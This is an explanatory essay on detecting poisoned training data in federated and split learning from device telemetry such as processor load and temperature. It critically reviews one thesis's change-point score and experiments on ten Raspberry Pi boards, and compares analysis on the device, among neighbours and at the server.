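# Device telemetry for detecting poisoned training: analysis on the device, among neighbours or at the server

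## Federated training, poisoning and the three places to look for it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held on many devices, without moving the data off them. Each device, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own examples and sends only the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to a server, which combines them into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photographs people take and the words they type would make good training data, but few people want to upload them.

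In federated training, nobody outside a client can inspect its data, so errors caused by a dirty camera or a dishonest owner pass into the shared model unflagged. One proposed remedy is to monitor each device's processor load, memory use, temperature and training time. Kuchida (2025) reported in *Edge Intelligence on Command*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, that these readings shift when the training data are corrupt. Someone then has to decide whether to analyse them on the device itself, among neighbouring clients or at the server.

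### One round of training

Suppose ten shops on a street each mount a small camera with a cheap computer inside, and the cameras jointly learn to sort litter into six kinds, such as glass, paper and metal. The shopkeepers label the pictures. Kuchida's test bed had the same structure, with ten Raspberry Pi boards (single-board computers) as clients, a laptop as the server, and photographs of six kinds of waste.

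A round of federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues introduced, begins when the server picks a random set of clients and sends each of them the current parameters, $w_t$. Every chosen client divides its data into small batches. For each batch it nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. It works through its whole dataset a fixed number of times and returns the result, which is $w_{t+1}^k$ for client $k$. The server then takes a weighted average:

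$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients, $n_k$ is the number of examples on client $k$, and $n$ is the total number of examples. If only some clients take part, the server sums over those clients and rescales their weights to add up to one, as in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019). The server sends out the new parameters at the start of the next round.

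A plain average puts no limit on how far one client can move a parameter. Suppose ten cameras each hold 500 pictures, so each has a weight of one tenth. If nine return 1.0 for a parameter and the tenth returns 3.0, the new value is 1.2. If the tenth returns 101, the new value is 11. Pillutla and colleagues therefore replace the average with an approximate geometric median, the point whose total weighted distance from the clients' parameters is smallest. This defence uses only the parameters, so it needs no telemetry. It withstands arbitrary corruption in up to half of the total weight but requires about three times as much communication as plain averaging.

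Devices in large deployments take part less regularly than the ten cameras, which can all train in every round. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described Google's production system for Android phones. Tens of thousands of phones might check in during a given period, and the server would typically select a few hundred. A phone took part only while idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The server ignored phones that reported late, and abandoned the round if too few reported in time. A phone in such a population may train once and not return for a long while, so a method that compares a device with its own past may have no earlier rounds to use.

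In split learning, the client runs the model's first layers and the server runs the rest. In Kuchida's version, a client passed its pictures through three layers that pick out visual features and sent the intermediate values to the server. The server finished the calculation, computed the loss, and sent back gradients, which the client used to adjust its own layers. The client does less computing than in federated learning and never holds the whole model, but the two machines must exchange messages for every shared training step. In the usual form, clients also train one at a time.

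In decentralised federated learning, there is no server, and clients send their parameters directly to their neighbours, the clients they exchange messages with. *Decentralized Federated Learning* (2021) describes the basic scheme as one local training step followed by one exchange between nodes; a later variant performs several of each. After an exchange, a client averages the parameters it has received with its own. If camera 7 exchanges messages only with cameras 6 and 8, its errors reach those two first and the rest of the street through them. No machine holds all ten sets of parameters or is authorised to expel a client from the whole network.

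### Poisoning and who causes it

Data poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the trained model is worse or misbehaves. In model poisoning, the client deliberately sends altered parameters, whether or not its data were corrupted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines poisoning as an adversarial attack during training, which excludes accidents. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) uses a broader definition that includes noisy pictures and mistaken labels as mild forms of poisoning. The broader definition suits telemetry better, because a processor log doesn't show whether the corruption was deliberate.

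Two examples of data poisoning recur in this field. In label flipping, someone gives training examples the wrong labels, such as labelling a bottle as paper. A blocked camera lens spoils the images instead, so a picture correctly labelled "glass" may show only half the bottle. An attack may aim to make the model worse at everything or to plant a narrow fault, such as making an otherwise accurate classifier label green cars as birds. Narrow faults are harder to catch because they barely change overall accuracy.

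Poisoned data end up as altered parameters, so data poisoning is formally a special case of model poisoning. It is less clear whether poisoned data can achieve everything that directly altered parameters can. *Advances and Open Problems* conjectures that model poisoning is provably stronger, while noting that no formal statement exists, and adds that many more clients may be able to corrupt data than to rewrite parameters. The difference matters for telemetry because corrupt data pass through the ordinary training program and could plausibly change how it runs. If a client instead trains normally on clean data and alters the parameters just before sending them, its processor does almost nothing unusual.

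A blocked lens can have three different causes, and much of the disagreement about telemetry comes from people having different causes in mind.

An honest owner may supply bad data, for example because mud has dried on the lens of camera 7 or the shopkeeper has mislabelled a batch of pictures. The owner is not hiding anything and would probably be glad to hear about the problem. Such failures are generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common, according to *Advances and Open Problems*.

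An outsider may tamper with what the device perceives, for example by taping over the lens or placing misleading objects in front of it. The owner is still honest and the device still runs its intended program. Such an outsider can easily corrupt images, but can corrupt labels only with difficulty and cannot edit the log of processor load.

A dishonest owner controls the device, so the owner can flip labels, skip training, rewrite the parameters, and also rewrite the telemetry meant to detect such behaviour.

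Pillutla and colleagues rank corruption by what an adversary must control. A sensor fault requires no control. Fixed data poisoning requires the power to replace the local dataset before training begins, and an adversary who adapts the data from round to round must also read the current model. Altering the parameters requires running arbitrary code in place of the training program, and a still more powerful adversary also misbehaves while the machines compute the average. The ranking leaves out falsified telemetry, which was not the paper's concern, but an owner who can replace the training program can presumably replace the monitoring program too. Kuchida's attacker falls partway up the ranking, as a participant who fully controls the local data but, by assumption, cannot interfere with the monitoring. That assumption is reasonable for mud and tape, but it holds for a dishonest owner only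 if something protects the monitor from its owner.

### What counts as telemetry

Device telemetry is data on how a device runs. Kuchida logged processor use, memory, disk activity and temperature on each board. Bonawitz and colleagues collected logs from phones showing how often and how long training ran, how much memory it took and which errors occurred, and automatic monitors raised an alert when the figures differed substantially from the usual pattern. The engineers were looking for malfunctions and harm to the phones, and they used the logs to find training running when it should not have been. They did not test whether the logs could detect poisoning.

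A defence can also use training metrics, chiefly loss and accuracy, which describe the model rather than the machine. In *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Englund and colleagues (2022) simulated ten clients and had the server compare the accuracy of each client's model with the average of all ten. In one test they gave random labels to 900 of every 2,500 pictures on two clients, which lowered the shared model's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points from a baseline of 80.4%. Over 16 rounds the check caught 16 of the 32 poisoned contributions and raised 3 false alarms among 128 clean ones. It caught only 6 of 32 contributions from "lazy" clients, which did no training and returned the server's parameters unchanged. A lazy client should stand out in a log of processor load, but Valadi and colleagues did not record one.

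The parameters are a third kind of evidence, and the server in that experiment needed them because it had to evaluate each client's model separately. Secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the clients' contributions, would have prevented this check. Telemetry is appealing partly because it does not require access to individual models. However, the three kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. Some of Kuchida's classifiers used the shared model's loss and accuracy as well as the device readings, so any success they had cannot be credited to telemetry alone.

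### Where the analysis can happen

Return to the street, and suppose that tape covers half the lens of camera 7.

If the analysis happens on the device, a program on camera 7 reads the camera's own log, which doesn't need to be sent to anyone else. The program compares the current round with camera 7's earlier rounds, or with a reference recorded while the board was idle or training on known clean data. When it raises an alarm, it can hold back the round's parameters or prompt the shopkeeper to check the lens, and the shopkeeper decides what to do next.

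When neighbours do the analysis, cameras 6 and 8 receive telemetry from camera 7 and compare it with their own for the same round. All three cameras are of the same make and do similar work in the same weather. In decentralised federated learning, the two neighbours can act on an alarm at once by leaving camera 7's parameters out of their own averages. Where a server does the averaging, they can only pass on a warning. Camera 2, at the far end of the street, receives no warning unless another device sends it one.

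At the server, the operator has telemetry from all ten cameras and can compare camera 7 with the other nine and with every earlier round on file. The operator can also act most directly there, because the server computes the average and can leave a client out of one round, reduce its weight or exclude it permanently. Valadi and colleagues had their server disconnect a client it had flagged three times in the last ten rounds. A decentralised network has no server and would have to add one just to collect telemetry.

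The training scheme does not dictate where the analysis runs, and the work can be split between places. Kuchida presents the method as on-device analysis, but the written algorithm scores each client in the server's procedure. It is therefore useful to check exactly what leaves the device in any proposal, and the possibilities fall into three levels.

The most detailed record a device can send is a raw trace, the series of readings itself. Four quantities sampled every ten seconds over a five-minute round come to 120 numbers. A device can instead send a summary score, such as Kuchida's Device Change Point Index (DCPI), which measures how far the device's rate of change points departs from a reference value. Change points are moments when the statistical behaviour of the readings shifts. The least a device can send is a yes-or-no verdict, poisoned or clean. The recipient of a trace can analyse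 it independently and reanalyse it when a better method becomes available. With a score, the recipient can still choose the threshold for an alarm but must rely on the sender's calculation, and with a verdict it must accept the sender's threshold as well. A camera that analyses its own readings can still send a verdict to the server.

People who favour different places for the analysis disagree on four questions. The first, detection power, is how many poisoned clients an analysis catches, how many clean ones it wrongly flags, and whether comparing a device with others works better than comparing it with its own past. The second, privacy, is what a neighbour or an operator could work out about a shopkeeper from a trace, a score or a verdict. The third, overhead, is how much traffic, energy and delay monitoring adds to small machines already busy training. The fourth, trust, is whether to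 believe telemetry from a device whose owner may be lying, and how far remote attestation, a signed proof of what software a device is running, can resolve that doubt.

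## Whether poisoned training shows in a device's telemetry

Telemetry can reveal poisoned training only if corrupt training data change how a device behaves, wherever the analysis runs. If tape over half the lens leaves camera 7's processor load, memory use and temperature unchanged, no analysis of the log can detect it. Nearly all the direct evidence that the log does change comes from Kuchida's thesis. An IEEE workshop in London accepted part of the thesis in 2025, but the workshop concerned large models on edge devices, the thesis's other subject. The poisoning experiments do not seem to have appeared in a peer-reviewed version.

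### One board and a thermal camera

Kuchida began with a pilot on a single Raspberry Pi 4. The board trained a classifier of Chinese traffic signs with no other clients, while a phone with a built-in thermal camera filmed its surface. In some runs, 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the pictures had wrong labels. In others, the same shares had a black patch over part of the image. The average temperature and the training time both rose with the share of poisoned pictures. With 20% of the pictures occluded, the board ran 5.3°C hotter than on clean data, and training took 18 to 22% longer, depending on the kind of poisoning. The thesis does not report the number of repeated runs or the spread of these figures.

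The longer training time may explain the higher average temperature. A board takes a while to warm up, so a longer run spends more of its time near full temperature and can have a higher average even if the processor works no harder. Poisoned data could lengthen a run because a model may need more passes over contradictory examples before it settles. This would only happen in a program that trains until the model stops improving, since one that makes a fixed number of passes would take about the same time with or without poisoned data.

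Kuchida credited the idea for the pilot to *ThermWare* (Garg, Shahid and colleagues, 2023), which the thesis wrongly describes as having shown that poisoned training produces abnormal heat. The study poisoned no data and trained no model on the monitored device. The researchers pointed thermal cameras at a BeagleBone Black, another single-board computer, and looked for heat from file writes and malware. A $500 camera detected writes of at least 400 kilobytes with about 80% accuracy, and a $10,000 camera exceeded 90%. When the board was idling as a simulated voice assistant, the detector identified all 40 malware runs. When the board was playing music, the detector missed eight out of ten network scans because it had learned to treat a busy processor as normal.

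Malware is an extra program, so it takes additional processor time. A half-covered picture of a bottle, however, goes through the same program as a clear one. Garg and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that heat can reveal what a device is running, but not the claim that it can reveal what the training pictures contain.

### From readings to a score

Mounting a thermal camera next to every device is impractical, so Kuchida's main test used readings that the boards could take of themselves. The Device Change Point Index uses change points in these readings. If a device's load stays around 70%, falls to 50% for a minute and then returns, the series has two change points.

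To find them, Kuchida used an algorithm called PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time, which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley published in 2012. It divides a series of readings $y_1, \dots, y_n$ into segments and looks for the division with the lowest total cost:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} C(\text{segment } i) + \beta m$$

Here $m$ is the number of change points, $C$ measures how badly a segment fits a simple description, and $\beta$ is a penalty for each change point. Kuchida used squared error for $C$, which is the sum of the squared distances between the readings in a segment and their mean. Take the readings 70, 70, 70, 50, 50, 50. As one segment, they have a mean of 60 and a squared error of 600. A cut in the middle reduces the error to 0 but adds one penalty, so the algorithm makes the cut if $\beta$ is below 600. With no penalty, it could cut between every pair of neighbouring readings and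 make each reading its own segment.

Trying every possible division would take far too long. PELT instead works through the series from left to right and keeps the lowest cost $F(n)$ of dividing the first $n$ readings, which it computes from the shorter stretches it has already solved:

$$F(n) = \min_{j<n}\left[F(j) + C(y_{j+1},\dots,y_n) + \beta\right]$$

The index $j$ is a candidate for the most recent change point. With squared error, once $F(j) + C(y_{j+1},\dots,y_n)$ is at least as large as $F(n)$, a division whose last change is at $n$ will never have a higher objective value, as more data arrive, than one whose last change is at $j$, so the algorithm can drop $j$ permanently. This pruning keeps the running time roughly proportional to the length of the series when change points occur regularly, and the answer is still exact.

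The count depends heavily on $\beta$, for which the thesis gives no value. The squared-error cost tests for shifts in the mean, although Kuchida describes it as sensitive to shifts in variance as well. If a processor's load begins to swing more widely around the same average, the method may find no change point, or several spurious ones.

The next step turns the count into a rate, the Change Point Index (CPI):

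$$\mathrm{CPI} = \frac{\text{number of change points}}{T}$$

where $T$ is the duration of the series. Three change points in 100 time steps give a CPI of 0.03. Kuchida measured this rate in two reference states, with the boards idle for an hour and with the boards training on clean data for ten rounds, and defined a threshold as the distance between the two:

$$t = |\mathrm{CPI}_{\text{idle}} - \mathrm{CPI}_{\text{clean}}|$$

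A device with an observed rate of $\mathrm{CPI}_k$ then receives the score

$$\mathrm{DCPI}_k = |\mathrm{CPI}_k - t|$$

and the algorithm treats it as suspect if the score is above $t$.

This rule is simpler than it looks. For $|\mathrm{CPI}_k - t|$ to exceed $t$, either $\mathrm{CPI}_k$ must be above $2t$ or it must be below zero. A rate of change points cannot be negative, so the alarm sounds exactly when

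$$\mathrm{CPI}_k > 2t$$

The rule sets an upper limit on the change-point rate, and that limit depends on how much the idle and clean states differ. Two invented cases show why this is a problem.

Suppose camera 7 has an idle rate of 0.010 and a clean training rate of 0.030. Then $t$ is 0.020 and the ceiling is 0.040. On a normal day with clean data, the camera's rate is 0.030, its score is 0.010, and it passes.

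Now suppose the camera's idle rate is 0.025, perhaps because it checks for software updates. It still trains at 0.030. The threshold falls to 0.005 and the ceiling to 0.010. The camera's score is 0.025, five times the threshold, so the rule flags it even though it is behaving exactly as it did during the clean reference run.

More generally, the rule flags a device running at its clean rate whenever its idle rate is between half and one and a half times that rate. This happens because the rule compares the device's rate with $t$, which is a difference between two rates, not the rate of any healthy device. When the idle rate is below the clean rate, a device running at its clean rate always scores its idle rate, as both examples show. The distance from $\mathrm{CPI}_{\text{clean}}$ would have been a more natural score.

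Kuchida argues that subtracting one reference rate from the other cancels the effect of unrelated software. This is true of the threshold but not of the rate measured on the device under test. If background software adds 0.015 to both reference rates in the first example, $t$ remains 0.020 and the ceiling remains 0.040, but the clean training rate rises to 0.045. That is above the ceiling, so the camera fails the test. The thesis reports no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the rule, so how often this happened on the real boards is unknown. It uses the score in correlations and statistical tests, and as an input to classifiers.

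### Ten boards and four kinds of poison

For the main test, Kuchida gave each of the ten Raspberry Pi boards a tenth of TrashNet, a public set of waste photographs, and had them train a small image classifier with about two million parameters. The four kinds of poisoning were label flipping, blurring, occlusion and steganography. Occlusion put a bright rectangle over part of the picture, and steganography hid a short text message in the lowest bits of the pixels' colour values, where the eye cannot see it. The poison affected 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30% of a board's pictures, on 1, 4, 7 or all 10 boards. Kuchida poisoned the data before training started and left the training program and the monitoring unchanged.

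In federated training, the DCPI rose with the level of poisoning for all four kinds. The correlation was 0.92 for steganography, 0.84 for blurring, 0.84 for occlusion and 0.76 for label flipping, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line. Clean boards in the same session supplied the reference for zero poisoning, which was a sensible control. Kuchida also cut the logs to each client's own training phase, so time spent waiting for the server did not count.

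In split learning, poisoned and clean devices differed significantly on a Mann-Whitney test, which uses ranks to test whether one group's values tend to be higher. The test statistic was zero, so the two groups' values did not overlap. A second split-learning experiment replaced the waste pictures with Chinese traffic signs and the small classifier with MobileNetV3-Small, a compact network pretrained on other images. Again, the score rose with the poisoning level and the groups did not overlap.

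One federated trial was less encouraging. Seven boards had blurred 30% of their pictures, the highest level of poisoning, and three were clean. Averaged over 20 rounds, the poisoned boards' scores were no higher than those of the clean ones, so an alarm triggered by high scores would not have detected them. Kuchida pointed instead to the greater spread of the poisoned boards' scores, which had a variance of 4.55 × 10⁻⁵ against 3.97 × 10⁻⁵ for the clean boards. The standard deviations are about 0.0067 and 0.0063, a difference of 7%.

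The trial used a Mann-Whitney test, which does not test for spread, so a significant result is little evidence that the poisoned boards were more erratic. The reported statistic, 12,532, is also impossibly large if each board contributed one score per round. There would then be 140 poisoned values and 60 clean ones, and the statistic cannot exceed the product of those counts, 8,400. Either the test used more data than the description suggests or the number is some other statistic.

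Averages over many sessions can rise steadily with poisoning even when readings from individual sessions overlap. The averages are useful for research on the mechanism, but a shopkeeper or an operator has to judge one camera over a few rounds. The trial with seven blurred boards is closer to that situation than the correlations are.

### How bad data could change the workload

During training, a processor performs the same operations on a mislabelled picture as on a correctly labelled one. The picture passes through the layers of the model, which produce a probability for each of the six classes. The usual loss for classifiers then sends back, for each class, the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If the model gives a glass bottle a probability of 0.7 for glass and 0.1 for paper, the values sent back for these two classes are −0.3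 and 0.1 with the correct label, but 0.7 and −0.9 if someone has labelled the bottle as paper. The larger values move the parameters further, but they don't change the number of subtractions or multiplications, and on ordinary hardware multiplying by 0.9 takes as long as multiplying by 0.3.

Kuchida attributes the changes in telemetry to disrupted gradients, and found that the gap between the gradients of clean and poisoned training grew with the level of poisoning, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.96 depending on the layer. This confirms that poison changes the values the processor handles, but does not explain how different values would produce more shifts in load or temperature.

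Slower convergence may well explain the pilot results, but it cannot easily explain those of the main test. There, every federated client made five passes over its data in each round and every split-learning client made one, so a poisoned client had as many steps to compute as a clean one.

Kuchida used early stopping, ending a federated session when the shared model had gone five rounds without improving. Clean sessions typically converged within 40 rounds, but with all ten clients poisoned at 30%, training stopped around round 7. Poison therefore made these sessions much shorter, whereas it had made the pilot's runs longer. The boards are still warming up for most of a short session, and a climbing temperature probably contains more change points than a settled one. Because all ten boards stop together, this cannot separate a poisoned board from a clean one within the same session, but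 it could make poisoned sessions look different from clean ones when the data are pooled. Where all ten boards were poisoned, the session had no clean board to compare them with.

Another possible cause is the handling of the image files. A blurred picture or one with a flat rectangle compresses better than the original, so a device that reads it from disk in every pass may read fewer bytes and decode them faster. Steganography could have a larger effect, because JPEG compression generally destroys a message hidden in the lowest bits. Anyone who saves such pictures to disk therefore needs a lossless format, with larger files and a different decoder. The thesis does not describe how the boards stored their pictures. If decoding is the cause, the telemetry reflects the file format, and an attacker who used the original format would not be detected this way.

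The energy used by some operations does depend on the data. Chips use slightly more power when more bits flip between one value and the next, and some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero. In sponge poisoning, an attacker raises energy use by training the model so that as many of its neurons as possible produce non-zero outputs, which leaves such hardware with few multiplications to skip. The attack is meant to raise consumption when the finished model runs. None of Kuchida's four poisons is designed to do this, and an ordinary processor running standard layers multiplies by the zeros anyway. Evidence that sponge poisoning raises energy use therefore would not show that mud on a lens does.

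In federated training, the more harmful the poison was, the less consistently it moved the score. This suggests that disrupted learning may not be what raises the score, because the most harmful poison should then move it most consistently.

| Kind of poisoning | Correlation of DCPI with poisoning level | Accuracy with all ten clients poisoned at 5% | Accuracy with all ten clients poisoned at 30% |
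|---|---|---|---|
| Steganography | 0.92 | 51.5% | 51.2% |
| Blurring | 0.84 | 46.3% | 41.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.84 | 49.4% | 46.1% |
| Label flipping | 0.76 | 50.3% | 36.6% |

Label flipping did the most damage at 30% and had the weakest correlation with the score. It is also the only one of the four poisons that leaves the images unchanged. Steganography, which alters a colour value by at most one step in 256, did the least damage and had the strongest correlation. These results fit an explanation based on image handling better than one based on disrupted learning, but they are not conclusive, because a correlation measures the consistency of an effect and not its size.

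The accuracy figures are also odd. Clean federated training reached 73.6%. Hiding an invisible message in 5% of the pictures on all ten boards lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points, but raising the share to 30% lowered it almost no further. Label flipping at 5% on four boards lowered accuracy by 10.7 points, whereas much heavier mislabelling on two clients in ten lowered it by only 1.4 points in the simulation by Valadi and colleagues. That comparison is rough because the models and pictures differ. Still, the results from the boards suggest that accuracy depended much more on whether a client counted as poisoned than on how many of its pictures were bad. Perhaps the poisoning code changed the size, format or some other property of all of a client's pictures. If so, that change could have affected the telemetry too.

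An experimenter could test this with a sham treatment, passing clean pictures through the poisoning code, saving them in the same way without altering their content, and training on them for the same number of steps. If the score still rose, the cause would be the code or the files. The control is easier for label flipping, because the pictures can stay where they are.

### Heat and background load

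Even if poisoning changes a device's telemetry, other causes may change it more. Kuchida tested this by running 4, 8 or 12 background processes alongside federated training, each using about a tenth of one processor core. Training alone used roughly 70% of a board's capacity, and twelve processes used most of the rest. The idle and clean reference rates stayed stable, and the DCPI still separated poisoned from clean clients at all three levels of load, although the results for label flipping were inconsistent.

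The test was a fair start, but it used a steady load, which is the easiest kind for this method to handle. The change-point rate rises when work starts and stops, and a constant addition to the processor's work has little effect on it. A street camera that wakes every few minutes to upload footage or compress a recording would produce many more shifts than the test's twelve continuous processes, even if its average load were lower.

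Other measurements on the same model of board show that a benign workload can change telemetry greatly. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Thermal Stress on Heterogeneous IoT-Based Federated Learning*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits on clean data, using three Raspberry Pi 4 boards and three Jetson Nanos (small computers with graphics processors). When they ran a demanding program on one of a Raspberry Pi's four cores, a pass over its data took about six and a half minutes instead of 26 seconds. Processor use rose from around 70% to nearly 100%, and the temperature rose from 30–40°C to around 60°C. The shared model's final accuracy was about 99% with or without the extra load.

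By comparison, the 5.3°C and the 18 to 22% of extra time in the pilot are small. Gu and colleagues imposed about as much extra load in total as Kuchida's twelve processes, which together took about 1.2 cores, but their load slowed training dramatically. One likely reason is that a program that occupies a whole core makes the training threads wait for one another, while processes that each need a tenth of a core can fit in between. "Background load" covers very different situations, and a detector that tolerates one may fail in another.

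Cooling also affects a device's temperature. Two of the Jetson Nanos had fans and ran at 30 to 35°C during normal training. The third had no fan and fluctuated between 40 and 55°C while doing the same work. A fan clogged with dust would therefore change the temperature by more than the heaviest poisoning did in the pilot.

A busy client also affects the telemetry of the others. In a federated round the faster clients must wait for the slowest, and Gu and colleagues saw the processor use and temperature of unstressed boards fall while they waited. One overloaded camera could therefore alter the logs of every camera on the street. Kuchida keeps only the readings from each client's training phase, which removes much of this effect if the monitor knows when training starts and ends. A board that has cooled while waiting will still warm up again at the start of the next round. The heavy load also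 sometimes left gaps in the logs, probably because the logging program could not get enough processor time, so telemetry can be least complete when a device behaves most unusually.

Gu and colleagues suggest monitoring processor use, temperature and power for signs of thermal stress. Kuchida uses much the same readings to look for poisoning, so an operator could not tell from an alarm alone whether thermal stress or poisoning had occurred.

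Kuchida's laboratory kept most of these influences out. A thermostat held the room at about 23°C, all ten clients were the same model of board, and network cables connected them to the server. By contrast, a camera above a shop door is exposed to afternoon sun and cold nights, and its connection is wireless. Slow warming over a morning may add few change points, but passing clouds could add many. The thesis acknowledges some of this, warning that ordinary software on phones can imitate the effects of poisoning, that failing hardware can distort the readings, and that the method works best on devices with a single stable task.

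Each board also received a random tenth of the same pictures, so all ten had similar numbers of pictures and a similar mix of classes. Outside the laboratory, a camera by a bottle bank would photograph mostly glass, and one by a newsagent mostly paper. A device with twice as many pictures would also train for about twice as long. Even without poisoning, any of these differences might change how a device runs or make it look unlike the rest.

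There is some evidence that honest variety and real faults are hard to tell apart even with much richer information. Kuchida, Salazar and colleagues, in *EdgeLLM*, later tested fault diagnosis on ten Raspberry Pi clients, with no attacker involved. Each client reported its training time, battery level, label counts, recent losses, parameter changes and the colour statistics of its pictures. A small language model on a nearby computer compared these reports with a clean baseline and named the most likely problem. It was right in all ten trials in which the pictures had changed in brightness or colour or had become noisy, but in only seven of the ten in which clients merely had very uneven mixes of classes. Several of the study's errors were diagnoses of changed pictures when the pictures had not changed. The success with changed pictures is not evidence that device telemetry works, because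 colour statistics describe the images directly. The errors are more relevant here, because a processor log contains far less information.

### What the classifiers may have learned

The most quotable results in the thesis are the accuracies of its classifiers. Kuchida treated each client's record for one training round as a sample, labelled it poisoned or clean, and trained two standard classifiers on 80% of the samples. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier gives a new sample the label most common among the training samples closest to it. With the DCPI as their only input, the two were right for 77% and 75% of the remaining samples in federated training, and for 81% and 78% in split learning. (Adding the shared model's loss and accuracy raised the best federated result to 87%, but those are not device telemetry.)

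With 1, 4, 7 and 10 poisoned clients in equal numbers of sessions, 22 of every 40 client records are poisoned. If the sessions were equally long, a program that always answered "poisoned" would be right 55% of the time. The classifiers were more accurate than that, so they detected some difference between poisoned and clean clients, but the poisoning itself may not have caused it.

One shortcut for a classifier comes from how the samples were divided into training and test sets. Federated training supplied about 120,000 samples and split learning about 40,000. These were divided 80:20, but the thesis does not say whether rounds from the same session were kept together. If the division was random, rounds 11 and 13 of board 4 might be in the training set and round 12 in the test set. All three rounds come from the same board on the same day, have the same label, and probably have similar scores.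 A nearest-neighbours classifier can then label round 12 correctly by recognising its session, without having learned anything that would help with a new session.

A result from Kuchida's traffic-sign experiment supports this worry. On the DCPI alone, the random forest reached 81% and the nearest-neighbours classifier 78%, but a support vector machine, which usually draws a smoother boundary between classes, reached only 52%, little better than chance. The thesis leaves this result out of its 80% average for the DCPI. If poisoned devices just had higher scores, a single cut-off would separate them fairly well, and a support vector machine should be able to find it. One would expect a large gap between the methods if the labels depended on many small clusters of scores, such as those of individual boards and sessions. The support vector machine's settings, which the thesis does not report,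 may also have been unsuitable.

The choice of poisoned boards could provide another shortcut. Kuchida's example of the comparison within a session has clients 1 to 7 poisoned and clients 8 to 10 clean. If the boards were always poisoned in that order, board 1 was poisoned in every poisoned session, and boards 8 to 10 only when all ten were. Someone who knew only which board a sample came from could then be right 70% of the time. No two boards are quite identical, and a slightly loose heat sink might be enough to identify one. In the trial with seven blurred boards, the three clean ones did not differ significantly from one another, which offers some reassurance, though only from one trial.

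Both shortcuts are easy to remove. The poison should rotate among the boards, and the test set should consist of entire sessions that the classifier has never seen, preferably from new boards. Until someone runs that test, 75 to 81% is best read as the accuracy of recognising poisoned rounds within one set of laboratory sessions. The classifier would have no earlier rounds from a newly installed camera to rely on.

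## The case for analysing telemetry on the device

If poisoned training leaves a trace in a device's telemetry, that trace appears on the device first. Supporters of local analysis would run the detector there, without sending the readings elsewhere.

Privacy is the most obvious reason to analyse telemetry on the device. Kuchida, who favours a "local-first" approach, warns that processor load and training time can reveal a user's activity patterns even when the pictures and parameters never leave the device.

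Local analysis can also stop a bad update before the camera sends it. This matters most under secure aggregation, because the server cannot subtract camera 7's contribution from the sum.

The camera's software can also use information that a remote analyst lacks. It can attribute a jump in load at noon to the camera uploading footage, and it can compare today's training round with earlier ones on the same processor and heat sink. A server would need the camera's list of running programs to do this as well. The camera alone cannot determine whether a heatwave has affected the whole street.

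Finally, on-device analysis continues when the network fails. A camera that loses its connection halfway through a federated round can still finish training, score the round and warn the shopkeeper. This advantage mostly disappears in split learning, because the client cannot train without the server.

### From baseline to decision

A local detector needs a baseline before it can score anything. Kuchida could guarantee clean data for the reference runs in the laboratory, but a shopkeeper may not be able to. If camera 7 already had mud on its lens when the shopkeeper installed it, the baseline would include the mud, and later rounds with the same mud would look normal. The supplier could avoid this by shipping the camera with a small set of checked pictures for its first training runs.

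*FIDELIS* (2025) uses a similar idea for a detector that inspects gradients. Each client trains on a public dataset and records nine statistics of the gradients in every batch. It then summarises each statistic in five numbers, 45 in all. By repeating this while simulating many different clients, it collects enough examples to train its own detector, so it doesn't have to trust somebody else's.

Once the baseline exists, the device records its readings during local training, converts them into a score and compares the score with a threshold. It must finish before the upload is due. Memory is unlikely to be the obstacle. In *Federated Isolation Forest for Efficient Anomaly Detection on Edge IoT Systems*, Vasiljevic (2025) trained a detector on small devices to spot unusual temperature readings, using less than 160 kilobytes of memory. In a test that did not involve poisoned training, it was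 over 96% accurate, and its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was above 78% in every configuration.

After an alarm, the device can send the update with a warning attached instead of withholding it. This leaves the server to decide whether to use the update, but it also discloses the alarm.

Withholding a camera's update in one round out of 40 does little harm, even if the alarm is false, but sending a shopkeeper up a ladder is more trouble. If the false-alarm rate is 5% per round and errors are independent between rounds, a clean camera has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm in 40 rounds. It would therefore be sensible to withhold the update after any alarm but call the shopkeeper only after several. False alarms do more damage when they repeatedly affect the same camera. For example, the camera beside the bottle bank may supply most of the street's pictures of glass,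 and a detector that mistakes its unusual workload for poisoning would keep those pictures out of the model.

### Where Kuchida's analysis ran

The thesis says its "on-device analysis" needs no centralised oversight, but its algorithm puts the scoring in the server's procedure. In each round, this procedure collects an update from every selected client, finds the change points in that client's readings, and computes the score and threshold. According to the accompanying text, clients calculate their own scores, so the intended design may have been local scoring followed by a check at the server. If a score is too high, the procedure uses a classifier to estimate the amount of poisoning. It then averages all the updates, including those from flagged clients.

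In the experiments, a monitoring program collected readings during training and a database stored them for later analysis. The thesis does not identify the machine that held the database. The classifiers learned from the pooled records of all ten boards.

Each device therefore took its own measurements, but the analysis was done later on combined data from many devices. Kuchida reports no trial in which a board scored its own round and held back an update. A board could do so in principle, because the DCPI requires only that board's readings and its two reference rates. It could also run a classifier trained elsewhere. How well either method would work on a board acting alone is unknown.

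### What a client-side filter adds

Researchers have tested client-side detection more thoroughly with other kinds of input. The detectors in the rest of this section inspect training data, parameters or gradients rather than hardware telemetry. They are evidence that a client can usefully run its own checks, but not that processor load or temperature is worth checking.

Anley, Genovese and colleagues (2025), in *FLIFRA*, combined a filter on each client with a reputation scheme at the server. At least 100 clients per round trained a model to recognise attacks in network traffic. The filter was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits a set of records at random values of random features until each record is alone. If most connections last less than a second and one lasts an hour, a random cut on duration will probably isolate the long one at once. The score of a record $x$ is

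$$s(x) = 2^{-E(h(x))/c(n)}$$

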